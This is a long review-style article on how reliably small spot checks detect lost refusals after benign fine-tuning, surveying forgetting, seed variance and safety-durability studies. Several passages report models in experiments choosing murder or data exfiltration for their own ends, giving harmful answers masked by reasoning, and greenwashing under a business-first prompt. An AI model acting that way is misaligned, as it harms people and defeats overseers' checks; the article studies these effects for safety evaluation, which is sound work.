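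Very little reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan cut the model off after 256 tokens, usually before it had finished, the drop for the 75% model shrank from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a stock sentence about thinking carefully also seemed to hide some of the change, though the evidence for this is weaker. Misaligned reasoning followed by a safe answer occurred in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model doesn't seem to have been reasoning its way to a bad answer and then covering it up. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

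The results on harmful requests count against the claim about canonical prompts. With reasoning off, training only on correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate on these requests by 31 points and Llama's by 19, compared with the unmodified models. Neither model became detectably worse on self-interest, so benign fine-tuning hurt plain refusals first, at least in this pair of tests. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory, and Llama's drop is about the smallest that 35 questions can detect.

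Averaging can also hide a regression. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score of the model trained on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

The study has considerable limits. Kaplan tested only two models, of eight or nine billion parameters, with a single training run for most of the harmful shares. He caused the change deliberately with harmful data, so the retailer's refund conversations might not produce anything like it. The models with reasoning turned on ran on different servers, whose readings varied by up to three points. He also discarded replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer. When he instead cut long reasoning short and kept the answer, the 75% model showed a drop of about four points even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The main experiment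 therefore probably overstated how completely the drop was hidden.

Reasoning also doesn't generally make a model look safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched reasoning on and off in four sizes of an earlier model, Qwen3, and counted unsafe final answers to harmful requests. Reasoning raised the rate at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in one case and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest model. In the same family, *SafeRBench* (2025) reports more risk with reasoning in the smallest model, less in mid-sized ones, and more again in a very large one. Both studies compared the settings in models without further fine-tuning, so they don't contradict Kaplan's finding about what fine-tuning changed. But they show that a tester can't assume in advance that one setting is the stricter test. The retailer's engineer should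 at least use the setting that her customers will get.

### One training run, one answer

The engineer tested a single fine-tuned model. Repeating the same training on the same file could give her a noticeably different one, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed controls these choices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Using two small open models and several harmless datasets, they produced 150 checkpoints and tested them on 440 unsafe requests.

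In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced models that complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Some of that gap comes from random word sampling at test time, because repeated tests of one unchanged checkpoint also gave different scores. Scores generally varied more between repeats for fine-tuned models than for the original models. One checkpoint refused to write an insult about Asian students and scolded the user, then produced a xenophobic attack when the researchers ran the same prompt again.

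The direction of the change was much more reliable than its size. Fine-tuning on the standard datasets raised compliance for every combination of open model, dataset and seed. Kaplan trained three of his models twice and found that the pairs agreed within their margins of error. A large loss of safety will therefore probably show up with any seed, but comparing two recipes that differ by a few points requires several training runs of each. Repeat runs are expensive, and Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider the trade-off between training five models once each and getting a more robust estimate from five runs of one model.

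Repeating the questions also helps, up to a point. For one of the models Larsen tested, a single answer matched the majority of five answers on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Across the four models, the median prompt that produced full compliance needed about two attempts. Asking five times would therefore often expose such a prompt. But this median includes only prompts that failed at least once in 20 runs, and a prompt that fails once in a thousand attempts would almost always have looked safe.

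### A broken model can pass

A model can pass a safety check because it has lost the ability to answer anything. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark. Garbled text can also improve the score. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns that adjusting a model's internals too strongly to increase refusals makes its output degenerate, so a lower attack success rate need not mean more refusals. Larsen found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, but says this may be because the replies were less coherent.

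If the retailer's fine-tuning had gone badly wrong, the model might answer every message with a line about the returns policy, and it would still pass all ten of the engineer's questions.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on five harmless datasets and tracked both safety and accuracy on the new task. Two of the datasets trained the models to reply with a single letter or with "true" or "false", and some models then replied to everything that way. In one prompt, a supposed murderer asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, and a model trained on the true-or-false questions replied "FALSE".

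A person reading that reply would probably count it as harmless, if odd, but the automated judge labelled it unsafe, along with many other one-word answers. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27% before fine-tuning to 49% for the version of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored best on the single-letter task. The researchers attribute such jumps to the judge mistaking a loss of ability for a loss of safety. A broken model can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on who or what reads the replies.

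Even when the replies made sense, the choice of test could reverse the result. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave clearly fewer harmful replies than the original on one safety benchmark and more on another. A team that used only one of them would have reported an improvement or a regression, depending on which it chose.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how coherent the replies to safety prompts are before trusting any safety score. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model was trained to answer, such as multiple choice. For a cruder check, the engineer could add a few harmless questions from outside her business to the ten and see whether the model still answers them sensibly.

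## Do neural networks forget last what they learned first?

The statistical case against canonical prompts holds regardless of the order in which a model loses its refusals. The argument's other claim, that a model loses its most reinforced refusals last, needs evidence about how networks forget. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network can abruptly lose its ability to do an old task when it trains on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The loss is uneven, and the best-known finding is that networks tend to keep the examples they learned early. Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify small images.

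### Examples that a network never forgets

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) tracked individual pictures through ordinary training, in which a network sees each one many times. A forgetting event occurs when the network labels a picture correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. A picture is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again.

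The researchers trained networks five times on each of three datasets and counted the pictures that were unforgettable in all five runs. These made up 91.7% of a set of handwritten digits, 75.3% of the same digits with their pixels scrambled in a fixed pattern, and 31.3% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The unforgettable photographs were mostly easy to recognise, such as a plane in a clear sky. When the researchers gave a fifth of the photographs wrong labels, none of the mislabelled ones was unforgettable.

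In another experiment, a network trained alternately on 5,000 photographs that had no forgetting events and 5,000 that had at least one, spending 20 epochs (passes through the data) on each group at a time. It forgot very little of the first group while training on the second, but much more of the second while training on the first. So whether a network forgets a photograph during ordinary training gives some indication of whether it will forget that photograph when training moves on to other data.

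The link with early learning was weaker. Pictures that the network first classified correctly later in training tended to have more forgetting events, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.56) and there were many exceptions.

### A correlation of 0.995

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, reported a far stronger one. They defined the learning speed of an example as the share of training epochs after which the network classifies it correctly:

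$$\text{learning speed} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbb{1}\left[f^e(x)=y\right]$$

Here $E$ is the number of epochs, $f^e(x)$ is the network's label for picture $x$ after epoch $e$, and the bracket is 1 if that label matches the true label $y$ and 0 otherwise. A picture that the network gets right from epoch 11 of 100 onwards has a learning speed of 0.9, while one that it gets right only from epoch 81 onwards has a speed of 0.2.

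The researchers trained ten networks for 100 epochs on half of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, and then for another 100 epochs on the other half. Accuracy on the old classes fell sharply when the classes changed. They counted a test picture as remembered if a network labelled it correctly at the end of both stages. They grouped pictures that a similar share of the networks remembered and averaged the learning speeds in each group. Across the groups, the correlation between average learning speed and the share of networks that remembered the pictures was 0.995.

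It would be easy to conclude that learning speed predicts the fate of a single picture almost perfectly. But the figure describes group averages, and averaging cancels most of the differences between individual pictures. If the underlying relationship is a straight line with correlation $r$, and each group contains $n$ pictures, the correlation between group averages is roughly

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/n}}$$

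The old classes had 5,000 test pictures. Suppose these fell evenly into eleven groups, from pictures that no network remembered to pictures that all ten did, with about 455 in each. A correlation of only 0.42 between individual pictures would then produce 0.995 between the groups, although learning speed would explain just 18% of the variation in retention. (This is an illustration, not an estimate of the true figure, which could be higher.)

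Combining several networks also raises correlations. In Toneva and colleagues' data, the number of forgetting events per picture had a correlation of 0.892 between two training runs. When they summed the counts over five runs and compared them with the sums from five others, the correlation rose to 0.976. The standard formula for averaging out random noise predicts exactly this rise, so the pooled figure adds no information about any single network.

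The definition of "remembered" is also a problem, because a network can't remember a picture it never learned, and such pictures have low learning speeds. Suppose all ten networks learn one picture, only two learn another, and later training erases a random half of what each network knows. About five networks would remember the first picture and about one would remember the second. Learning speed would correlate with retention even though it had no effect on forgetting.

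This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Hacohen and Tuytelaars saw the same pattern in the training pictures, which networks of this kind usually learn almost completely. It also appeared in two other datasets and in smaller networks. The tendency looks real, but it would predict what one network will do with one example much less reliably than 0.995 implies.

### What rehearsal changes

Engineers often reduce forgetting with a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that they mix into the new training. Hacohen and Tuytelaars tried buffers holding 4%, 12% and 40% of the old training pictures, chosen at random. With larger buffers, the networks kept most of what they had kept with smaller ones, as well as pictures they had learned more slowly. Buffer size correlated closely with the average learning speed of the remembered pictures (a magnitude of 0.966, again between averages).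 Even with larger buffers, the networks still lost the slowest-learned pictures first.

The best pictures to store for rehearsal were the ones networks learned at a medium speed. Networks tend to remember the pictures they learn fastest whether or not they rehearse them, and to forget the ones they learn slowest either way, so rehearsal makes the most difference for the pictures in between. Leaving both groups out of a 4% buffer raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.7% to 89.0%.

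*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in language models too, both in pretrained models and in those trained to follow instructions.

### What compression removes

Average accuracy can also hide uneven losses from compression. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared groups of 30 pruned and 30 unpruned networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Removing 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.0%, but accuracy on 372 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of the thousand classes would do so by chance, so most of the 372 differences must be real. The mildest form of quantization produced 58, close to the number expected by chance.

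The researchers then picked out the photographs on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. Even the unpruned networks got only 40% of these right, compared with 77% of all photographs. A study with 85 participants found that 44% of these photographs required a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Both figures were 9% for other photographs.

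The damage fell mainly on photographs that were already difficult for the networks. Given the S-shaped curve, almost any disturbance should have this effect, so the result isn't strong evidence for a special order of forgetting. The researchers also removed weights gradually while the networks were still training, so a pruned network may never have learned some of the photographs it appears to have forgotten.

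*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined how pruning affects rare groups, using networks trained to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly classified people as blond rose by half for men and by 6% for women. The researchers attribute this difference to the shortage of blond men in the training data.

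Their other error rate doesn't fit that account so well. The networks missed 63% of blond men before pruning and about 68% after it, while for blond women the figure rose from 19% to about 27%. On this measure the common group lost more than the rare one, perhaps because the networks had learned so little about blond men to begin with. The jump in wrongly labelled men was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.9% to 1.4%. Compression affects some groups more than others, but the rarest examples don't always lose the most accuracy.

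### Do language models follow the same order?

*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024) compared the order of learning with the order of forgetting in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers turned 21 existing tests, on subjects such as common sense, science and toxic language, into questions with two possible answers. They trained the model in three stages for each test.

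1. Fine-tune the model on the correct answers.
2. Train it on the same questions with answers chosen at random, until it forgets.
3. Fine-tune it on the correct answers again.

They counted a question as forgotten when the model's confidence in the correct answer dropped to 0.6 or less, and as learned when it reached 0.6. The questions the model relearned first tended to be those it had forgotten last, a correlation they call "consistent, modest". They left out questions that the model never learned or never forgot. This avoids the problem with Hacohen and Tuytelaars's definition, but it also discards the most durable answers.

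The model's initial confidence partly predicted which tests it would forget, but not which questions within a test. Confidence may therefore not be a reliable way to rank individual refusals by how likely they are to be lost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, so the order of learning may depend more on the model's starting state than on the difficulty of the questions.

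The study differs from the retailer's case in two ways. Its learning order comes from how the model relearned after deliberate damage, not from the original training. Also, training on random answers directly disrupts the old task, while the retailer's refund conversations contain nothing about bombs. But the study also found that training can damage performance on tasks very different from the training data. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately, yet it began to guess when asked whether one sentence follows from another.

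### When the first things learned are the first to go

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found the opposite order. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar with four levels, in which each symbol expands into a pair of symbols at the level below. In a version where every symbol had six possible expansions, the models learned the lowest level first, and each higher level took about six times as long as the one below it.

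The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. Before fine-tuning, about half of the expansions in the models' output were ones the new data left out. This share fell almost to zero at every level, but it fell first at the lowest level, which the models had learned first. Each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below.

The likely reason is that the lowest rules govern neighbouring tokens, where the statistical pattern is strongest. A strong pattern is quick to learn, and when new data break it, the model gets an equally strong signal to change. If so, a behaviour that is learned quickly can also be lost quickly, and learning speed doesn't show how firmly the behaviour is fixed.

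This result gives some support to the objection that customer-service data might remove flat refusals first, but how much depends on how the model generalizes. In the grammar experiment, the new data covered the same situations as the old data but left out some of the old responses. The refund conversations contain neither refusals nor harmful requests, so they would suppress refusals in the same way only if the model generalized from helping with refund questions to helping with bomb questions.

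The models in Luo and colleagues' experiments also stopped using the old rules long before they lost the ability to interpret them. A model trained on English and French, then on English alone, almost stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but it recovered immediately if French returned to the training data soon enough. When a model stops refusing harmful requests, the refusal behavior might therefore be suppressed rather than erased, though users would get the same harmful answer either way.

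### Which examples do today's models lose?

Studies of realistic training rarely record the order in which a model learned things, but several show what it loses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared about 30 pairs of models before and after further training. It counted the questions that each model answered correctly before and wrongly afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Without that correction, two models guessing at random between two options would appear to forget 25% of the questions. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. However, instruction tuning caused larger losses on culture and general knowledge while mathematics often improved, so the gains would have hidden the losses in an overall score.

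Language models can lose factual recall quickly during fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), recall of facts about individuals collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new individuals, before the model had learned much about them. The collapse didn't occur when the fine-tuning data came from the original training set.

Habits of style can fade even more than knowledge. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that after instruction fine-tuning, use of formatting such as bullet points, tables and emojis dropped by 41% in Llama models and 47% in Gemma models, but by only 7% in Qwen models. Performance across languages fell by up to 29%, with the worst loss in Llama and almost none in Gemma. The order of forgetting seems to vary by model family.

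Models learn chat formatting and refusals largely in post-training, which comes late. If early learning protects a behaviour, refusals as a group should be fragile, including the canonical ones. A model might keep refusing the engineer's ten questions after it has stopped refusing others, but still begin to answer them before it forgets any chemistry.

### Simple or well practised?

The largest problem with extending these results from photographs to refusals is that a network may learn an example quickly either because it is simple or because the training data contain many others like it. Canonical prompts are probably both simple and similar to many training examples. Hacohen and Tuytelaars treat learning speed as a stand-in for simplicity, while the claim about spot checks is about reinforcement from similar examples. Neither their experiments nor those of Zhang and colleagues separate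 the two explanations.

The choice of new probes depends on why some refusals last longer than others. If they last because they were simple to learn, the engineer should add requests whose harm is hard to recognise, even on familiar subjects. If they last because the model practised them often, she should add requests on subjects that safety training rarely covered, even if the requests are blunt.

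Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) came closest to separating them in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained networks on half of a dataset, continued training on the other half, and recorded when the networks permanently forgot each example from the first half.

- **Simplicity:** In a mixture of handwritten digits and colour photographs, the networks learned the photographs more slowly but didn't forget them sooner.
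- **Frequency:** In another dataset, groups ranged from 500 pictures down to 32. The networks learned large groups much earlier, but group size barely predicted when they forgot a picture.
- **Wrong labels:** The networks forgot mislabelled pictures fastest, even though they had learned many of them at the same time as correctly labelled ones.

Here neither simplicity nor frequency did much to prevent forgetting, and learning an example late didn't lead to forgetting it early. But both halves of the data came from the same source, so the later training kept practicing the same skills, whereas the retailer's refund data give the model no practice in refusing. Maini and colleagues also showed, in a simplified mathematical model, that rare examples with no counterpart in the later data are remembered for a while but forgotten if training continues long enough.

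Other work suggests that retention depends on practice. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) found that extra practice on a task made it more durable, wherever it came in the sequence. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found that models forgot examples more slowly if they had seen them more often, and forgot hard examples more slowly than easy ones. The finding about hard examples seems to contradict Hacohen and Tuytelaars, but the two studies measured different things. *Measuring Forgetting* used privacy attacks, which try to detect traces of particular training examples. An easy picture leaves little trace, because a network that had never seen it would probably label it correctly too.

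Theory hasn't settled this question. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) derives upper limits on forgetting that depend on the amount of data per task. But it gives every task the same amount, so its results can't show whether extra training on one task makes the model less likely to forget it when learning the next.

An experiment on refusals would have to vary the simplicity of the requests independently of the number of training examples. Researchers could invent some dangerous substances, which the model would not have encountered in pretraining, and train the model to decline requests for them. It would get a thousand training examples for some substances and only ten for others. In both groups, some requests would name the substance and others would describe it indirectly. The examples of each kind should be spread through the same period of training, since a refusal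 trained more recently may last longer for that reason alone.

The researchers would then fine-tune the model on refund conversations, with several seeds, and test it on new wordings at frequent checkpoints. The decisive comparison would be between blunt requests that the model had rarely practised refusing and indirect requests that it had often practised refusing. If the model kept refusing the blunt requests for longer, the better explanation would be simplicity, and if it kept refusing the indirect ones for longer, the better explanation would be practice.

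Researchers would also need to compare requests that started with the same margin, so that they didn't mistake a larger starting margin for slower forgetting.

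## Does heavier safety training make a behaviour last longer?

The case against spot checks assumes that a model loses its most reinforced refusals last. "Most reinforced" is ambiguous, however, because it could describe at least four properties of the training:

- **Number:** how many examples of the behaviour the model saw.
- **Strength:** how hard the training pushed on the weights, which depends on settings such as the size of each adjustment and how much of the model may change.
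- **Timing:** how early in its training the model met the behaviour.
- **Variety:** how many kinds of situation the examples covered.

The engineer's bomb question probably ranks high on number of training examples. It may not rank high on the other properties, since most refusal training comes late and a thousand near-identical refusals provide little variety. The properties also tend to occur together in practice, so most experiments change several of them at once.

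### Training a behaviour in, then washing it out

To test how durable a behaviour is, researchers train it into a model, train the model further on harmless, unrelated data, and measure how much of the behaviour is left. Any loss of the behaviour is called wash-out. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used this test to compare two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B. Another team had fine-tuned both versions on answers expressing a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to protect its own interests. Before that, the team had trained one version on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a step called midtraining.

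The test placed each model in simulated scenarios where it could commit murder or smuggle out data for its own ends. The unmodified Qwen did so in roughly 40% to 46% of them, much more often than either trained version. de la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on generic instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the unmodified model, while the midtrained version had lost 39%.

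Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, recovered during the same training, so capability tests alone would have missed the loss.

Each version went through the later training only once, so the exact percentages could be partly due to chance. The two versions also started with different rates of misbehaviour. In a separate set of measurements, the midtrained version misbehaved in 4.3% of scenarios before the later training, and the version without midtraining in 12.3%. If those figures applied here and the unmodified rate was 43%, the version without midtraining would have gone from 12% to about 39%, losing about 1.5 of margin, and the midtrained one from 4% to about 19%, losing about 1.7.

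This is only an illustration, because de la Fuente and Conmy warn against combining numbers from the two sessions. It also makes the version without midtraining look better than it should, because that version had almost no improvement left to lose. But it shows that midtraining may have protected the behaviour mainly by giving it a larger starting margin, rather than by slowing the loss. If so, a tester could better predict which refusals will survive by looking at their margins than at their training history.

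The timing of the harmless data also mattered. When the researchers mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to generic questions with about 10,000 examples of the target behaviour from the start, the model misbehaved in 4% of scenarios. In a separate run that used such answers only after the model had learned the behaviour, the rate was 41%, about the same as for the unmodified model. The retailer's refund conversations also come after the safety training, though a person or another model may have written them.

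### Is earlier training more durable?

Midtraining adds examples and also shows them to the model earlier. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of quantity and timing in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained small language models on general web text, post-trained them on a target subject such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. In the key experiment, every model saw the same music data once, but the researchers varied how much of it came during pretraining.

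Models that got all their music data in post-training were best at predicting new music text immediately afterwards. But after the chemistry training, models that had trained on some of the music data during pretraining were better. Splitting the music data between the two stages gave the best retention.

In another experiment, the researchers continued post-training until it stopped helping. The models then had almost identical music scores regardless of how much music data they had seen in pretraining, but those that had seen more forgot less during the chemistry training. A music test given before the chemistry training could not have shown which models would forget less.

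Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simplified linear network. The tasks share some of the network's internal features, while other features are useful only for the target task.

1. Ordinary pretraining never activates the specialised features, so the network doesn't learn them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data comes from the target task, a specialised feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. A strong feature can therefore become learnable even if $\alpha$ is small.
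2. Post-training can adjust a feature that the network already has but can't create one from zero. A network without specialised features can improve on the target task only by altering the shared ones.
3. Later fine-tuning overwrites the shared features. It leaves the specialised ones alone, because the new data never activate them.

If refusals work the same way, training on refund conversations would damage refusals that rely on features the model also uses for customer service, but not refusals that rely on separate features. It is far from certain that they do, because the main experiments used models with 135 million parameters, with a check at one billion, and measured how well the models predicted text on a subject, not whether they refused requests.

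Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* and found that starting earliest was not always best. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety material at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The material consisted of harmful web pages rewritten with warnings and context, and conversations in which an assistant declines a request. Every model then received the same post-training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics.

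With ordinary sampling, the model that started at 20% was the safest after the mathematics training. The model that started at the beginning complied with more harmful requests, even though it had seen more safety material and seen it earlier. The researchers suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before safety material can teach it more than shallow rules. But the best starting point depended partly on how the researchers generated the answers. When they used a search method that discards draft replies the model itself marks as potentially unsafe, the earliest start gave the best results.

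Safety training during pretraining can still protect a model much better than post-training alone. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety post-training to two 1.7-billion-parameter models, only one of which had also been trained on safety material throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model with safety pretraining largely kept its refusals, while the other complied with harmful requests much more often. The first model had received more safety data, earlier and in more forms, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

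Their main experiment suggests that safety training doesn't have to start during pretraining. They took a model with ordinary pretraining and had it write replies to safety prompts. At each token, they trained this student to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the safety-pretrained model. After the same post-training, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the student's average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had only the post-training.

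The student acquired this durability after its pretraining had finished, but not every kind of extra safety training was enough. Shang and colleagues report that the method needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and practice on the student's own replies. What the model learned from each example seems to have mattered, as well as the number of examples and when the model learned from them.

### Swapping the order

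If being trained first were enough to protect a behaviour, any behaviour should last better when it is trained first. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models for safety then helpfulness, and also in the reverse order. The models worked as agents, using simulated tools to carry out tasks.

Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how large. A model that had not had Plaut's safety training guessed a dose and changed the medical record. After the safety training, it asked for the dose instead. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived the helpfulness training as

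$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where $S$ is the safety score after each kind of training. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training removed none of the gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84. In the reverse order, the persistence of helpfulness was only about 0.1 at one training setting and 0.04 at the other. Safety survived in first place and helpfulness did not, so the order alone can't explain the result.

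Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already be close to the most helpful behaviour available. A model that asks the user to choose between clear options typically scores 3 out of 3 for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training would raise its score little by changing this behaviour. Acting at once without checking scores 3 for helpfulness but only 0 or 1 for safety, so safety training strongly discourages it. On this account, a behaviour lasts when removing it would do little to improve the model's score in later training.

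The helpfulness training may simply have been weak, which Plaut doubts but could not rule out. All four models were already fairly helpful before it began, so they had less room to improve. The study also used only one benchmark, where safe behaviour mostly meant being cautious and checking with the user. A flat refusal would score 0 for helpfulness on the same scale, so helpfulness training might remove the engineer's canonical refusals much more easily.

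### Can extra safety examples speed up the loss?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence against the simple claim that more safety training makes safe behaviour last longer. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with two and seven billion parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started with better safety scores but lost them faster, and ended up with worse scores than models trained on fewer. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

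They call this tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity. Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, but its capacity is limited, so it has to divide that capacity among all the data it has learned from. It does best overall by giving priority to the largest dataset. When new data disturb the model, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

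$$F \propto |D_i|\,\Delta_i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the change in the distance between the model's outputs and that dataset, and $F$ is the force of the disturbance. The formula also describes two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes about a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

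This could explain why later training erodes safety more than general knowledge, but it doesn't explain the experiment very well. Ten times as many safe examples should make the safety spring stiffer, so by the formula the same force should stretch it less. Ji and colleagues attribute the rapid fall to the model with more safety training having moved further from its pretrained behaviour. That might explain a faster fall, but not why the model finishes below one with less safety training.

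Fine-tuning on unsafe answers trained the models to do the opposite of what they had learned, so the result may not apply to benign fine-tuning.

A developer can also add safety examples to the later fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more of these examples does not always make the model safer, and that adding too many leads it to reject harmless requests.

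### A heavier dose with weaker results

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, found that the most intensive training produced the least robust behaviour, the reverse of what they expected. They trained three versions of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to weigh the welfare of people, nature and AI systems together. All three used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The rank controls how many weights it adds.

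The researchers then gave each version business decisions in which one option would do irreversible ecological harm. They increased the pressure across prompts, for example by naming a single measure of success or threatening to decommission the model. In a second test, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to use warm language about sustainability but base its decisions on short-term business results.

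| Version | Training | Harmful choices at highest pressure | Average harmful rate with the business-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | None | 17 of 22 | 97% |
| Lightest | Plain text, rank 16 | 1 of 22 | 7% |
| Middle | Rank 16, extra weight on key words, added stories of recovery | 4 of 22 | 31% |
| Heaviest | As in the middle version, but rank 64 | 7 of 22 | 60% |

Every trained version did much better than the unmodified model, but among the trained versions, those with heavier training gave in more often. The order was the same when the models could answer in free text.

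The "dose" in this study is a combination of training settings, not a number of examples. Northen and Wang changed both the weighting of words and the mix of documents between the lightest and middle versions. The middle and heaviest versions are easier to compare because they differ mainly in rank, but their results differ by only three scenarios out of 22. They trained each version only once, and testing the same three models in several formats can't show whether other seeds would give the same order.

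The software that ran the models also affected their scores. When Northen and Wang updated one library, the unmodified model's average score on the main pressure test fell from 0.250 to 0.196. That drop is about two thirds of the whole spread between the three trained versions on the same test.

The most important limit on what these tests show about durability is that they applied pressure only through prompts. The weights did not change, and the researchers left resistance to further training for later work. Whether a behaviour resists threats in a prompt may not predict whether it would survive training on a thousand refund conversations. De la Fuente and Conmy compared training methods under wash-out and found that a behaviour survived about equally well whether they had trained it in with LoRA or by adjusting all the weights. The comparison was small, but it gives no sign that changing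 more of the model makes a behaviour last longer.

### Decisions that resist instructions

Some trained behaviours are hard for an operator to change. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to decide whether a platform should remove various posts. They then gave the models a stricter or more lenient policy and counted how many of the relevant decisions changed.

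Under a lenient policy on hateful posts, Llama reversed 67% of its decisions to remove offensive posts but only 23% of its decisions to remove hate speech. Barreto and colleagues conclude that models resist the policy most on the clearest cases. This looks like good evidence that canonical behaviours last longest.

However, the lenient policy still required the model to remove posts that dehumanize people, and the study labelled the whole hate-speech category "remove". When Llama kept removing such posts, it was mostly following the new policy, but the study counted this as resistance. The same problem affects the study's most striking figure, that a stricter policy on medical claims changed only 10% of Llama's decisions to allow a post. Many of those posts were true, and the stricter policy also allowed true claims.

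Comparing only posts on which the policy demanded a change gives a more reliable picture:

| Required change | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Stop allowing false medical claims | 17% changed | 83% changed |
| Stop removing medical claims that mix truth and falsehood | 85% changed | 87% changed |

When instructed to change, Llama readily became more lenient but strongly resisted becoming stricter, while Mistral moved easily in both directions. The study doesn't measure how much training each decision had received, so it can't link these differences in resistance to reinforcement of any kind.

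Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on each policy, and in several cases the decisions seemed to become harder to change. Some of this apparent effect comes from the same way of counting. After training on the strict policy for hateful posts, Llama still allowed almost all the inoffensive posts it had allowed before, which matched the training labels.

### Which kinds of reinforcement protect a behaviour?

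Early exposure has the best support as a way to make a behaviour last longer, because Feng and colleagues varied it while holding the amount of data fixed. But Sam and colleagues' results suggest that the best time to start may be somewhat after the beginning of training. The evidence on the number of examples is mixed, and there is little evidence that stronger updates help.

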